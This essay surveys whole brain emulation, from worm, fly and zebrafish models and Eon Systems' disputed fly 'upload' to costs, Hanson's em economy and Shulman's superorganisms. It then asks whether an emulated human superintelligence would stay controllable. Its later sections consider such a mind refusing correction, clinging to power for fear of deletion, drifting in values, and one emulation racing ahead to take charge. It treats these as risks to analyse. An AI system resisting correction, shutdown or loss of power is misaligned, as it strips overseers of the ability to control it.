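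Forty years later, nobody has a faithful emulation. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, has a simulated worm that crawls, but signals pass only from the neurons to the body, so the worm can't react to its surroundings. BAAIWorm, published in 2024, added signals from the body back to the neurons. It models 136 of the neurons in fine detail, and its simulated body zigzags towards an attractive chemical much as a real worm does. Its builders checked five of the neuron models against electrical recordings and compared the activity of the whole network with calcium imaging. The imaging comparison is limited as a test, because they had already adjusted the synapses until the network produced realistic activity.

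The worm is hard to emulate partly because its wiring doesn't reliably show where signals go. In 2023 Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and watched how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took routes that the connectome didn't predict, because many travel outside the synapses. Neuropeptides carry some of these signals, and according to Zanichelli and colleagues no simulation of the worm includes them. Researchers also lack basic electrical measurements for most of the worm's neurons, and its body bends so much that individual cells are difficult to follow under a microscope.

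### The larval zebrafish

A zebrafish larva is transparent, so a microscope can record activity in most of its brain. For the ZAPBench dataset, Lueckmann and colleagues recorded over 70,000 neurons in one fish for two hours while it performed nine tasks, such as swimming against a moving background. They also scanned the same fish's brain, and in 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues expected its connectome, a map of the brain's wiring, to be ready in about a year. Modellers very rarely get wiring and activity from the same animal. But the imaging is about a hundred times slower than the fish's fastest neurons.

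Models of the fish so far cover parts of the brain or single behaviours. Vishwanathan and colleagues (2024) built a simple model from the wiring of about 3,000 neurons that help the fish hold its eyes still. Although the wiring came from one fish, the model correctly predicted how strongly each group of neurons responds to eye position in 20 others. Another group built simZFish, which uses vision to hold its position in moving water, and the design also worked in a physical robot. Each unit in simZFish's network stands for a population of neurons, and the connections come from recordings rather than a wiring map. simZFish therefore shows that such a circuit could produce the behaviour, but real fish might be wired differently.

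### The fruit fly and the Shiu model

In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the connectome of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 proofread neurons and over 50 million synapses. The same month, Philip Shiu and colleagues turned an earlier version of the connectome into a working model. The model has over 127,400 neurons, about 91 percent of the published total, which just passes the threshold for "whole brain".

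The model is very simple. Incoming spikes push a neuron's voltage up or down, the voltage leaks back towards its resting level, and the neuron fires if the voltage crosses a threshold. Every neuron has the same threshold and the same timing. The strength of the connection from neuron *j* to neuron *i* is

w_ij = W × s_j × n_ij

where n_ij is the number of synapses from *j* to *i*, and s_j is +1 if neuron *j* excites its targets and −1 if it inhibits them. Software had predicted each neuron's main neurotransmitter from the microscope images, and the team took the sign from that. W is one constant for the whole brain, and it is the only number they fitted. They chose it so that firing the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second drove a motor neuron called MN9, which helps extend the fly's proboscis, to about 80 percent of its maximum rate.

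They then activated the model's taste neurons and the touch-sensitive neurons of its antennae, recorded which other neurons responded, and compared the results with calcium imaging of real flies. They also silenced neurons in the model and checked the predicted effects by silencing the same neurons in living flies, and they used light to test whether activating particular neurons was enough to produce a behaviour. Of the model's 164 predictions, 91 percent were correct. The model also led to a new hypothesis, that a little-understood class of taste neurons inhibits feeding, and a companion study used the model to find the circuits that make a walking fly stop.

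This is the best evidence so far that wiring alone can reveal a good deal about behaviour. But the tests mostly concern feeding and antennal grooming, which are well studied and fairly fixed. The model's neurons are silent until something stimulates them, its synapses never change, and it has no hunger or arousal to alter its responses. Flies may also be an unusually easy case. Mineault points out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that fly brains are very similar between individuals and that wiring drives their function, while in the mammalian cortex much of the function comes from learning.

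### The fly that Eon Systems "uploaded"

In early March 2026 Eon Systems, a startup that wants to emulate human brains, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae and then eats. A few days later its chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. Eon planned to emulate a mouse within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*.

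The company explained its method in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (Eon Systems, 2026). Shiu was one of the five people who did the work, and his model serves as the brain. It runs in a loop with a simulated body:

1. An event in the virtual world activates the matching sensory neurons. Sugar on a leg activates taste neurons, for instance, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.
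2. The brain model calculates how activity spreads through the connectome over the next 15 milliseconds.
3. The program reads a few of the neurons that carry commands to the body. Two neurons called DNa01 and DNa02 control turning, oDN1 controls forward speed, others start grooming, and MN9 starts feeding.
4. The body carries out these commands for 15 milliseconds. Its movement changes what the fly senses, and the loop begins again.

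The body is NeuroMechFly, which other researchers built from an X-ray scan of a real fly. It has 87 joints, and its controllers had already learned to walk by imitating living flies. The brain model therefore set the speed and direction, and the controllers moved the six legs to match. In a real fly, the ventral nerve cord, the insect's counterpart to a spinal cord, largely controls the legs, but Eon did not model it. A real fly also has over 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from the brain.

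Many neuroscientists objected to the word "uploaded". The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that the body's built-in controllers for walking and grooming hide the brain model's mistakes, because they would turn even random signals into fly-like behavior. The virtual world was also so simple that the fly may have had only one sensible action at each moment. The glowing neural activity in the video came from a separate model of the fly's visual system. Lappalainen and colleagues built that model and trained it to detect motion in film clips, so it does not describe any particular fly's brain.

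Eon Systems concedes most of this. It calls the visual activity "somewhat 'decorative'" because it had little influence on what the fly did. The engineers chose by hand how strongly a neuron's firing should affect, say, the speed of a turn. The company compares its few command neurons to a car's steering wheel and pedals, from which an observer can predict a lot about where the car will go without simulating the engine. It also says that nobody should yet take the results as proof that structure alone can recover all of a fly's behaviour. Andregg defended calling the work an upload, telling The Verge that he sees different levels of uploading and doesn't consider it all-or-nothing.

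That defence uses the word "upload" too loosely. If any model with real wiring in it is a partial upload, Shiu's model was one in 2024, before it had a body. Eon did something useful by connecting a brain model and a body model that other people had built, and the loop lets researchers test better versions of both. But the video adds almost nothing to the evidence that the brain model is accurate, because a short script that made the body groom when dusty and eat when it touched sugar could have produced much the same scene.

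### Flies in video games

Other researchers had already mapped the nerve cord that Eon left out. Two maps of it appeared in 2024, and in 2025 Berg and colleagues released a single connectome of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with about 166,000 neurons. Because it covers both, modellers can in principle follow a signal from the eyes to the neurons that move the legs. By September 2026 Google and the Janelia Research Campus had released version 1.0 of the male map.

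Hobbyists took up the new version within days. Leong's *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* (2026) describes how Alex Wormuth connected it to the video game *Doom*. His program feeds each frame of the game to the fly's sensory neurons and uses the resulting activity to move the player. When the player takes damage, the program sends two dopamine-releasing cells a pulse meant as a learning signal. Another programmer used the connectome to steer Super Mario, who often ran into walls. Leong thinks such projects confirm that the map has practical uses.

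Mineault examined the code where he could find it and was less impressed. The developer of a demonstration using the rhythm game *Beat Saber* said that the system had overtrained on one track, did not work on others and made little use of what the simulated fly saw. Other projects train a flexible program on top of the connectome, or adjust the connections until the simulated fly plays well. A trained network with almost any wiring might then learn the game, so we can learn little about real flies from its success. Mineault concludes that nobody has uploaded a fly and that a complete loop from sensation to movement through an intact connectome is still a research problem. The Allen Institute, a neuroscience research organisation in Seattle, reports an estimate of three to eight years for full emulations of the fly and the larval zebrafish.

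### The mouse

Researchers have reconstructed a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex containing about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, but people have proofread only a small fraction of the neurons. Current projects aim for ten cubic millimetres. Simulations are also partial. The Allen Institute describes a model of a column of the visual cortex with 230,000 neurons, while Schons's essay for Asimov Press gives 50,000. Even the higher figure is only 0.3 percent of a mouse's neurons.

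A complete map depends mainly on the cost per neuron, which has fallen sharply. Zanichelli and colleagues put this cost, in 2025 dollars, at $16,500 for the first worm connectome and about $100 for recent work on larval zebrafish. Most of the saving comes from using less human labour. Reconstructing a fly neuron took 11.2 hours of human work in 2018, and FlyWire reduced this to 19 minutes of proofreading.

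The Wellcome Trust's 2023 estimate for mapping a whole mouse brain works out at roughly $100 to $300 per neuron. Schons's newer estimate of $100 million, or about $1.40 per neuron, is lower because of expansion microscopy, protein barcodes and Google's tracing tool PATHFINDER.

Proofreading makes up nearly all of Wellcome's total, so most of the saving has to come from there. If PATHFINDER does make proofreading 84 times faster, Wellcome's $7–21 billion falls to $83–250 million. That could still use up Schons's entire budget, leaving nothing for imaging. To reach $100 million, barcodes would have to remove much of the remaining proofreading, and expansion microscopy would have to bring imaging well below the $200–300 million that Wellcome expected. This is possible, but nobody has yet mapped even one percent of a mouse brain.

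### The human brain

The largest piece of human brain that anyone has imaged finely enough to see synapses is a cubic millimetre of temporal cortex. Researchers have identified about 16,000 cells in it and fully proofread the reconstructions of 104.

The 2024 simulation at Fudan University had as many neurons as a human brain but not its wiring. The researchers estimated the connections from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, which was far too coarse to show individual cells. They gave each neuron 600 synapses on average, between a fifth and a tenth of the real number. The simulation ran at 1/120th of real speed, so the five minutes of brain activity it covered would have taken about ten hours to compute. The project showed that computers can simulate 86 billion very simple neurons. It could not show whether a person's memories or character would survive being copied, because the model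 did not contain them.

Other researchers build "digital twins", models fitted to recordings of brain activity. ABC Color's *Crean 7.000 cerebros digitales 'gemelos' para investigar la mente humana* (2026) reports on a study that made them for about 7,000 people in 16 countries. Each twin represents the brain as 90 connected regions, averaging nearly a billion neurons each. The researchers adjusted each twin until its simulated MRI signals closely matched that person's scan at rest. A twin has no thoughts or memories, but the researchers don't need it to, because they want to find out why some people develop diseases such as Alzheimer's. The twins did reveal differences between healthy people and patients.

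The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a larger project at Stanford University, in which scientists will spend five years collecting data to train a model of the human brain. It reports that questions remain about whether this is feasible or useful. The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes ten rounds of experiments, each adding a different kind of mental function. In the first, volunteers watch and listen to natural scenes, remember them and describe them. A powerful MRI scanner records where brain activity occurs, and then sensors record its timing by detecting the magnetic fields of active neurons. Monitor's *Znanstveniki gradijo računalniški model človeških možganov*, a Slovenian report, compares the planned model to a large language model that learns from brain activity instead of text.

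Such a model would therefore be a learned imitation, not an emulation. The scanners average over so many neurons that very different wiring could produce the same signals. The model might be very useful in medicine, but we would have no reason to expect it to behave like a brain in situations that nobody recorded.

Experiments on small animals suggest that brain activity is hard to predict far ahead, even with recordings of single neurons. Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained networks on the brain activity of 284 worms, and the networks could predict activity only about 20 seconds ahead. They estimate that predicting two minutes ahead would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. A network trained on the ZAPBench fish was better at predicting the next moment than at predicting further ahead when tested on a task it had not trained on, and first training it on two other fish did not help.

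### How would anyone know that an emulation is faithful?

There is no agreed test of how closely an emulation matches its animal. BAAIWorm has a reported mean squared error of 0.076 against calcium imaging, and Shiu's team reports that 91 percent of 164 predictions were correct, but nobody can tell from these numbers which model is more accurate. ZAPBench improves on this by giving everyone who models the zebrafish the same data and scoring method, but it only measures how well a model predicts neural activity. Zanichelli and colleagues want tests that also cover behaviour in a body and the response to deliberate disturbances, such as silencing a neuron.

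The Carboncopies Foundation is developing a Brain Emulation Challenge. It wants to compare an emulation's internal activity, as well as its behaviour, with the animal's, including when the animal isn't doing a task. One of its examples is the ring of neurons that acts as a fly's compass. In a faithful emulation, activity should move around the ring as the virtual fly turns. Eon says it is also drafting a framework for specifying an emulation's fidelity.

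A copy of a trustworthy person would have to pass a harder test, because it must match one individual and not just the species. Even genetically identical flies have individual habits, such as a preference for turning left or right that lasts for days. An experimenter could therefore try a simple version of the test by measuring a fly's preference, scanning its brain and checking whether the emulation turns the same way. The tests of Shiu's model could not show whether it matched an individual, because the fly that supplied the wiring was dead and the behaviour came from other flies.

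## How would an emulated person become a superintelligence?

An emulation of a person starts out only as clever as that person. Plenty of living people would outperform an emulation of a good chemist at most things. To get more out of it, its builders could run it faster, run many copies, organise the copies well, or alter the emulated brain.

These methods lead to different kinds of superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's 2014 book, explains the three kinds he distinguishes. A *speed* superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A *collective* superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together vastly outperform any existing system across many fields. This is a high bar because existing systems include companies and research communities, which already beat individuals at many tasks. A *quality* superintelligence can do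 intellectual work that humans cannot manage in practice, much as humans can do things that other animals can't. Bostrom thinks each kind could eventually build the others. For an emulation, speed and numbers mostly require hardware and good management, while quality probably requires changing the brain.

### Running the emulation faster

The 2026 forum memo estimates that an emulation would think about five times faster than the person it was copied from, although by Bostrom's figures electronic components can be ten million times faster than neurons. The emulation's speedup is so much smaller because each chip has to simulate millions of neurons and all the chips have to stay synchronized.

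The memo assumes 20,000 H100 chips, each simulating about 4.3 million neurons. The model advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, and no chip can start a step until it has received the other chips' spikes from the previous step. At human speed the chips have 100 microseconds for each step, and at N times human speed they have 100/N microseconds. Updating the neurons takes about 11 microseconds, and the rest must cover the synapses and the communication between chips.

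| Speed compared with a human | Time for each step | Time left after updating the neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 100 microseconds | 89 microseconds |
| 5× | 20 microseconds | 9 microseconds |
| 10× | 10 microseconds | None |
| 100× | 1 microsecond | None, and one network round trip takes about this long |

The limit of five times human speed applies only to this machine. With 44,000 chips, updating the neurons would take 5 microseconds, and ten times human speed might be possible if everything else took no more than another 5 microseconds. Adding chips can't produce a hundredfold speed-up, however, because it doesn't shorten the network delay. The memo's requirement that every chip wait for all the others at every step may also be too strict. Signals between distant parts of a real brain take milliseconds to arrive, so chips that simulate distant regions could exchange spikes in batches.

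Existing simulations are much slower than the memo's estimate. *Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports that the Fudan University simulation took two minutes to simulate each second of brain activity when the neurons fired about 30 times a second, and 65 seconds when they fired 7 times a second. Memory access and the connections between the chips both slowed it down. Some parts of the brain have 35 times as many outgoing connections as others, so the work is hard to divide evenly, and *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) explains that the total time depends on the slowest chip. Even at the lower firing rate, engineers would have to make this simplified model 325 times faster to run it at five times human speed.

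Smaller models run faster. Lu and colleagues list a simulated cat-sized cerebellum, with a billion neurons, that ran slightly faster than real time. A human-sized cerebellum, with 68 billion neurons, took 416 seconds to simulate one second.

Someone who did five years of thinking each year would be a formidable colleague, but hardly a superintelligence. They would still have to wait for laboratory experiments and other people, and they would reach the same problems sooner but get stuck on them just the same.

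### How many copies could run, and at what price?

Once one emulation works, making another requires only another available machine. The memo uses a forecast of the world's stock of AI chips, measured in H100-equivalents, to estimate how many machines there could be. The forecast is 40 million by the end of 2026, which would be enough for 2,000 emulations if all the chips ran them, or 20 if one percent did. For the end of 2027 it is 100 million, enough for 5,000 emulations with all the chips or 50 with one percent.

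These counts halve if an emulation needs 40,000 chips, the memo's pessimistic figure. That figure may be safer, since the central figure of 20,000 depends on deleting weak synapses without harming the copy. The conversion is also rough because H100-equivalents normally measure arithmetic, while memory determines how many chips an emulation needs.

Renting an H100 costs about $2 an hour, so 20,000 of them cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year. An hour of thought therefore costs $40,000 at human speed and $8,000 at five times human speed. The memo puts the cost of a senior knowledge worker at $200 an hour, which makes the emulation 40 to 200 times as expensive. Running the emulation at up to five times human speed adds no cost because the builders need all 20,000 chips for their memory anyway, and at human speed most of the chips' arithmetic capacity is unused. Going faster than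 that requires more chips.

### What would make emulations cheaper?

Better hardware is the most dependable source of savings. Besides chips with more memory, Lu and colleagues describe processors designed for spiking neurons, such as SpiNNaker and Loihi, which are meant to run in real time on very little power. Some progress is likely, but its pace is uncertain. The price of $8,000 an hour has to fall fortyfold just to match a well-paid human's hourly pay.

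Simpler neuron models would mainly make the emulation faster. Point neurons take roughly a hundredth of the computing that multi-compartment neurons need, so the time for updating neurons would fall from 11 microseconds to about 0.1, and communication would become the main limit on speed. The number of chips would barely change, because synapses take up nearly all the memory. No one yet knows whether such simple neurons would preserve a person.

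Compression could save far more, but it is also the most uncertain option. Developers would train a smaller network to reproduce the emulation's activity or behaviour, a technique called distillation. Carlsmith's estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain's performance at tasks corresponds to about 15 H100s, or $30 an hour, though reproducing a particular person might take more.

Much depends on what data the smaller network can learn from. If the brain divides cleanly into regions, developers could record the spikes entering and leaving each one and compress the regions separately. If they can use only the emulation's outward behaviour, they get much less information from each hour it runs. The memo offers a guess that a person's next few seconds could be compressed at moderate cost, but expresses much less confidence about how their beliefs and memories would develop over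 months. To learn that, the network might need examples spanning whole months or years. At $8,000 per hour of experience, one year would cost about $70 million and take 73 days to produce.

Compression also gives up much of what made emulation attractive, because the smaller model would be a trained network that only imitates the copy.

### Hanson's economy of copied workers

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson imagines a world full of cheap emulations, which he calls "ems", and uses standard results from economics and other sciences to work out what would follow.

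Employers in this world can train one em for a job and then copy it as often as they like. In a passage that the economics website Econlib reprints, Hanson writes that the most skilled ems can therefore be just as plentiful as any others. Competition drives wages down to within about a factor of four of the cost of running an em. Copies of about a thousand people do most of the work, and Hanson calls all the copies of one person a "clan". Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of the book, reports that he imagines clans with billions or even trillions of members.

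Many of these workers are short-lived. An em might begin the day by making "spurs", copies that each do one task, often lasting an hour of their own time, and then end or retire. This cuts costs by a factor of two or three, but anything a spur learns is lost. Factories can make hardware for new workers as fast as they make other equipment, so Hanson expects the economy to double every few weeks. If it doubled every month, it would grow almost 17-million-fold in two years.

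The em economy as a whole would be the superintelligence, if anything was. It would become one through the number of ems and their selection, training and speed. No single em would have to be cleverer than every human. Hanson compares typical ems to billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists.

Hanson's typical em runs at a thousand times human speed. If the emulation advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, the computer would have a tenth of a microsecond to compute each one. Light travels 30 metres in that time. Such an em would need compact, specialised hardware, which Hanson expects. He also thinks minds become too inflexible to compete after a few centuries of experience. At a thousand times human speed, three centuries pass in under four months, so employers would have to keep going back to younger saved copies.

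Two of Hanson's assumptions seem especially doubtful. He expected other kinds of AI to be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived, which looks unlikely given the progress of trained networks. He also predicts how ems would behave mainly from how people behave. Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2016) objects that employers would copy only a tiny, hand-picked group, and asks why they wouldn't choose the most "robot-like" people. If they did, ordinary human behavior would be a poor guide to how ems behave. Selection by employers would also weaken the case for control, since the most profitable person to copy may not be the most trustworthy.

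### Shulman's superorganism

Hanson's ems compete and trade much as people do. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argues that copies of one person could cooperate far more closely. He uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for its shared aims.

People work much better when they are rested and interested. Shulman imagines saving an emulation's state regularly and finding the moment when it worked best. Whenever a short task came up, the group would start a copy from that moment, let it do the task, then delete the copy and use the hardware for a fresh one. If a task required study, one copy would study first, and the group would make its workers from that copy's new saved state. He thinks this could multiply productivity severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. The group could also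 teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods and build the next generation from whichever learned best.

All this requires copies that accept deletion. Shulman cites a survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. More than a third leaned towards saying the person survives, and slightly fewer towards saying the person dies. Someone who thinks the person survives might regard deletion as no worse than losing the memory of a night out. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as some soldiers accept death. Only a few people need to be willing, because in a competitive market groups of their copies could outbid everyone else for hardware. Deleting copies after short periods would also leave them little time to drift from the group's values.

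In his reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson doubts that shared values would achieve so much. People who want exactly the same thing can still coordinate badly. Contracts could provide many of the same benefits, since a copy could agree before its creation to a fixed budget and to end when the money ran out. He also points out that copies adapt to different jobs, and what they learn may be hard to merge into a single mind.

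The merging problem seems the most serious obstacle to reaching superintelligence this way. One copy could spend a year mastering a subject and then become a thousand experts overnight. But if those experts each discovered something, they would have to explain it to one another in words, like any other colleagues. Copies of the same person would also tend to share blind spots, and *Superintelligence 5* notes that variety of knowledge and approach is one advantage a group can have over an individual.

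Nobody knows how much a thousand extra researchers would add, even if they were all different. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* finds preliminary evidence that groups often outperform individuals of similar average intelligence. One reader in the discussion under the reading-group guide claims that major advances per scientist fell at least a thousandfold between 1800 and 2000, and blames the way science is organised. Others reply that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. Copies would still face the harder problems, but a superorganism might suffer less from careerism and rivalry.

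### Altering the brain

Researchers must know how a brain's neurons and synapses behave to copy it, but they don't need to know how those parts produce a good idea. They would need to know this to improve the brain, unless they were very lucky. Altering the brain is therefore the least understood way to scale up an emulation, although it may be the only one that leads to a quality superintelligence.

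*Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) describes scanning a brain, loading it into a computer and then enhancing its processes. Hanson thinks brains are too complex and too poorly understood for anyone to reorganise them usefully at first, so he expects only a limited set of "tweaks", which might include enlarging or shrinking particular regions. He thinks ems are unlikely to lose major human capacities, and more likely to lose some of their inclination towards art, sex or parenting.

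Shulman describes a way to improve emulations without much understanding of how they work. Experimenters could alter the software to imitate drugs, surgery or genetic changes, try each alteration on copies, keep the rare improvements and delete the failures. He expects most altered copies to be cognitively impaired or mentally ill. If emulations can suffer, this would be a terrible way to treat them.

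Trial and error also improves only what the experimenters test. A change that raises an emulation's mathematical ability but slightly dulls its sympathy would pass a mathematics test. Researchers can check an unaltered emulation against recordings of the original person, but those recordings can't show how that person would think with the new abilities. If the altered copy reaches a different moral conclusion, it may have reasoned better than the original could, or the alteration may have damaged its judgement.

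Even if each change is small, the result may not be the same person. Shulman quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who distinguishes direct psychological connections, such as remembering an experience or still holding an intention, from continuity, which requires only overlapping chains of strong connections. A thousand small improvements might preserve continuity but leave few direct connections between the first version and the last. Hanson says it is unclear whether identity would fade gradually or break at some point as copies became more different.

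Continuity might satisfy somebody who wants to live on as an emulation, but it is not enough for control. The original person's decades of decent conduct are evidence about the brain that produced it, and this evidence weakens with each alteration. Making a person far more intelligent than any human would presumably take very large alterations.

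## Would an emulated human stay trustworthy?

The hope that an emulated person could become a controllable superintelligence depends on an argument from inherited values:

1. The original has acceptable values.
2. The emulation has the same values as the original.
3. Those values survive the speed, copying, alteration and power that would turn the emulation into a superintelligence.
4. Therefore the superintelligence has acceptable values.

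The argument needs all three premises. Someone who is 90 percent confident in each, given the ones before it, should be only about 73 percent confident in all three. Even if the conclusion is true, it doesn't guarantee control, because a superintelligence with excellent values might still refuse to let people correct it when it thought they were mistaken.

### Are human values good enough?

A perfect copy of a human mind has human values, and humans often exploit one another. The forum essay *3. Uploading* points out that Joseph Stalin had human values, and that nobody would have invented locks or police if human values made people safe for each other. A person can want good things for themselves without wanting them for everyone else. By the essay's standard, a safe agent's only self-interest would be in surviving to help others, and even very good parents don't meet that standard.

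The standard may be too strict, since the essay accepts that most people have a working conscience, and we already trust surgeons and judges with other people's lives. But laws, colleagues and rivals constrain them, so a decent person's record comes from a life in which bad behaviour was risky. That record is weaker evidence of how the person would behave if nobody could punish them.

Copying also creates a conflict of interest, because many wishes refer to the person who has them. People want to keep *their* house and live with *their* children. A faithful copy has the same wishes, so it and the original each want the same house for themselves. A perfectly accurate emulation of a selfish person would therefore put its own interests ahead of the original's.

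### Would a copy be loyal to its original?

The 2025 forum post *Alignment as uploading with more steps* is more hopeful, partly because it asks for less. Its author doesn't believe in shared "human values" and asks only whether a more intelligent agent can be aligned with one particular person. The post distinguishes two claims:

- **Weak sufficiency:** a typical emulation cares at least a little about its original.
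- **Strong sufficiency:** near-perfect alignment between the two is possible. The emulation could even act purely on the wishes the original had before the scan, with no special concern for itself.

The author argues mostly from introspection. They would not exploit their own emulation, and they believe that as an emulation they would feel protective towards their original. The original and the emulation would love the same family and friends and want to prevent the same disasters. If such an emulation ruled the world, it would protect the original and try to ensure that any successor it built did the same. The author is confident of weak sufficiency unless the builders do something careless, such as running the emulation 10,000 times faster than everything around it until it goes insane.

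The author thinks strong sufficiency holds approximately for some people but not for others. Torture could probably turn almost any emulation against its original. People also differ in how self-centred their wishes are, and an emulation of someone with very self-centred wishes would make a poor agent for anyone else, including its original.

This evidence is thin because it is mainly one person's forecast of their own feelings in a situation nobody has experienced. Weak sufficiency would also protect only the original person. One commenter describes meeting a charming chief executive who seemed to place no moral value on other people. An emulation perfectly loyal to him would still be dangerous to everyone else. The author replies that the builders should copy more than ten people, and eventually perhaps everybody, so that decent emulations could enforce norms together, as people do now.

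Copying more people makes it more likely that the decent ones outnumber the others, but also that at least one of them is dangerous. *3. Uploading* puts sociopaths and psychopaths at a few percent of the population. If the figure is 3 percent, a random group of ten people has about a 26 percent chance of including at least one, and a group of a hundred has a 95 percent chance. The others could probably contain that person if all the emulations had similar resources, but they might fail if the dangerous one got faster hardware or made more copies first.

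### Whom to copy first

*Uploading Brain into Computer* (Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy, 2018) gives the most detailed proposal for choosing whom to emulate. They compare the choice to deciding what sort of god we would like to have, and advise against a popular election. They propose a process closer to NASA's selection of the first astronauts. Volunteers from around the world would apply, take long personality tests, and then live with one another and the research team for as long as the project could afford.

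Feygin and colleagues would limit candidates for emulation to people between 21 and 65 with no serious brain injury and no convictions for violent crime. They would also exclude the project's own researchers, the researchers' families, and people with certain psychiatric diagnoses, including antisocial personality disorder, schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. They want someone compassionate and content who cares about the welfare of all people and has little interest in power. If possible, they would copy several AI safety researchers at the same time, so that the others could help if one emulation went rogue.

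A psychiatric diagnosis is a crude guide to whether somebody is honest. Feygin and colleagues also favour people who are passive and dislike conflict, but such people might give in to an operator who wanted to misuse them. Living together for months would reveal more than a questionnaire. Yet the commenter's chief executive was good with people, and someone who badly wanted power would have every reason to behave well until the scan.

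Willing volunteers would be unusual. Because the scan is fatal, Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* likens it to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success. A healthy person who agreed would have to tolerate risk far better than most people, firmly believe the copy would be them, or badly want something only an emulation could have. Feygin and colleagues offer volunteers a form of immortality, which would attract people with a strong desire to live forever. They also plan to support the original person for life, which would require that person to survive the scan.

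The builders could instead scan the preserved brains of people who had already died. Nobody would then have to give up years of life, so the volunteers would be less extreme, though they would still be people who had arranged to have their brains preserved. Some might have done so because they had thought hard about the future of AI, which could be an advantage.

Choosing people for their good judgement creates a political problem. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* suggests picking the first batches of uploads for their philosophical competence. A commenter replies that philosophical competence goes along with atheism, and that many people would therefore object that those chosen did not represent them. A religious believer might reasonably refuse to hand such power to a group with no believers in it, however honest its members were.

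### Could a copying error change someone's character?

Even if the builders find a suitable person, the copy could contain errors, some of them obvious. Live Science quotes Anders Sandberg's warning that flawed early scans might produce brain-damaged emulations, which we would have a duty to look after. An emulation that could not speak or recognise its family would never end up running a laboratory.

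The dangerous errors leave speech, memory and intelligence intact. An emulation might remember every promise the original made but feel slightly less bound by them, or find other people's distress a little easier to ignore. Its friends might blame this on the shock of waking up in a computer. If the original died in the scan, nobody could ask them what they would have done in the emulation's place.

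A fault in the update rules could change someone much more if it keeps pushing the same way. Suppose a fault shifts some trait by one tiny unit each day. If the direction is random each day, the trait will typically have shifted by about √*n* units after *n* days, which is about 60 units after ten years. If the direction is always the same, the shift is *n* units, or about 3,650 over the same period. An emulation running at five times human speed would go through those ten years in two calendar years.

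Builders would naturally try to correct faults by adjusting the model until it behaved well. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a company, OpenMind, that starts from an average of thousands of brain scans and gets incoherent activity. It adjusts the connections by trial and error, through the equivalent of several million years of brain processing, until a coherent mind called Emma appears. OpenMind then tests Emma's values and changes her again whenever she makes a choice it dislikes.

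By the end, Emma's values come from OpenMind's adjustments, so the good character of the people it scanned is no longer much reason to trust her. She is now something like a trained network with the anatomy of a brain. A careful copy of one person would need far less correction, but its builders would still weaken the argument from inherited values each time they adjusted it to improve its behaviour rather than to match measurements of the original.

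### Speed, drift and competition

An accurate emulation would still change, because people do. In the discussion under *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, one commenter says that their values differ from those they had ten years ago, so the values of a faster copy would soon diverge from their own. The author answers that people usually endorse how their values have changed. The commenter calls this mostly a tautology, since we judge the change by the values we have now. We can't ask the earlier person whether the change was an improvement by their standards.

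The author has a similar worry about strong sufficiency. After a single scan, the emulation would tend to drift away from its original, and it would have to keep studying the original to remember accurately what that person wanted. The author suspects that near-perfect alignment would eventually decline into caring a little, or perhaps into something worse. Continued study would be impossible after a destructive scan, which leaves no original.

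Running at high speed would also isolate an emulation. At five times human speed, a reply that takes a person one minute would seem to the emulation to take five, which is tolerable. At a thousand times human speed it would seem to take almost 17 hours, and at ten thousand times about a week. Emulations running at the same speed could keep one another company, but they would then get their sense of what is normal from one another, and that sense could drift across the whole group without any of them noticing.

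The same lapse of time is one of the attractions of emulation. Salamon imagines a project four years ahead of its rivals that runs its emulations a thousand times faster than people. That lead would give the emulations four thousand years of thinking time to spend on making AI safe. Over that period, roughly as long as separates us from the Bronze Age, their values could also change.

Competition could change a population of emulations even if no individual changed. Suppose 1 percent of copies are slightly more ruthless than the rest and leave 10 percent more successors in each round of copying. They would make up half the population after about 48 rounds, or about seven weeks if the owners made new copies every day. The owners could cause this without wanting ruthless copies, just by copying whichever workers get the best results.

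Owners who altered emulations could go much further. A commenter under the 2025 post imagines one company that uses only faithful emulations and another that builds minds with a working memory of a million items instead of about seven. The second company would probably win. The post's author hopes that regulation would stop it, or that emulations would find safe ways to improve themselves. Salamon warns that once people start editing brains, the results can quickly become inhuman.

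### Does power corrupt emulations?

*3. Uploading* argues that almost no autocrat turns out well for the citizens, and that superhuman abilities would make this worse. In the essay's scenario, several people become emulations and race to improve themselves. The one who improves fastest ends up in charge, and everyone else has to hope that this person is kind. Even a very moral winner might micromanage everyone and impose their own idea of a good life. The winner also wouldn't be content with a luxurious virtual world, since people also want security, admiration, and the power to make others do things their way.

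The essay acknowledges that real autocrats are a biased sample. Most of them wanted power and did terrible things to get it, so someone chosen by a careful committee might do better. But it also notes that dictators rarely retire, because they have made too many enemies to be safe afterwards. An emulation might fear giving up power from the start, because whoever took that power back could also delete it. Even a well-meaning emulation might therefore cling to power.

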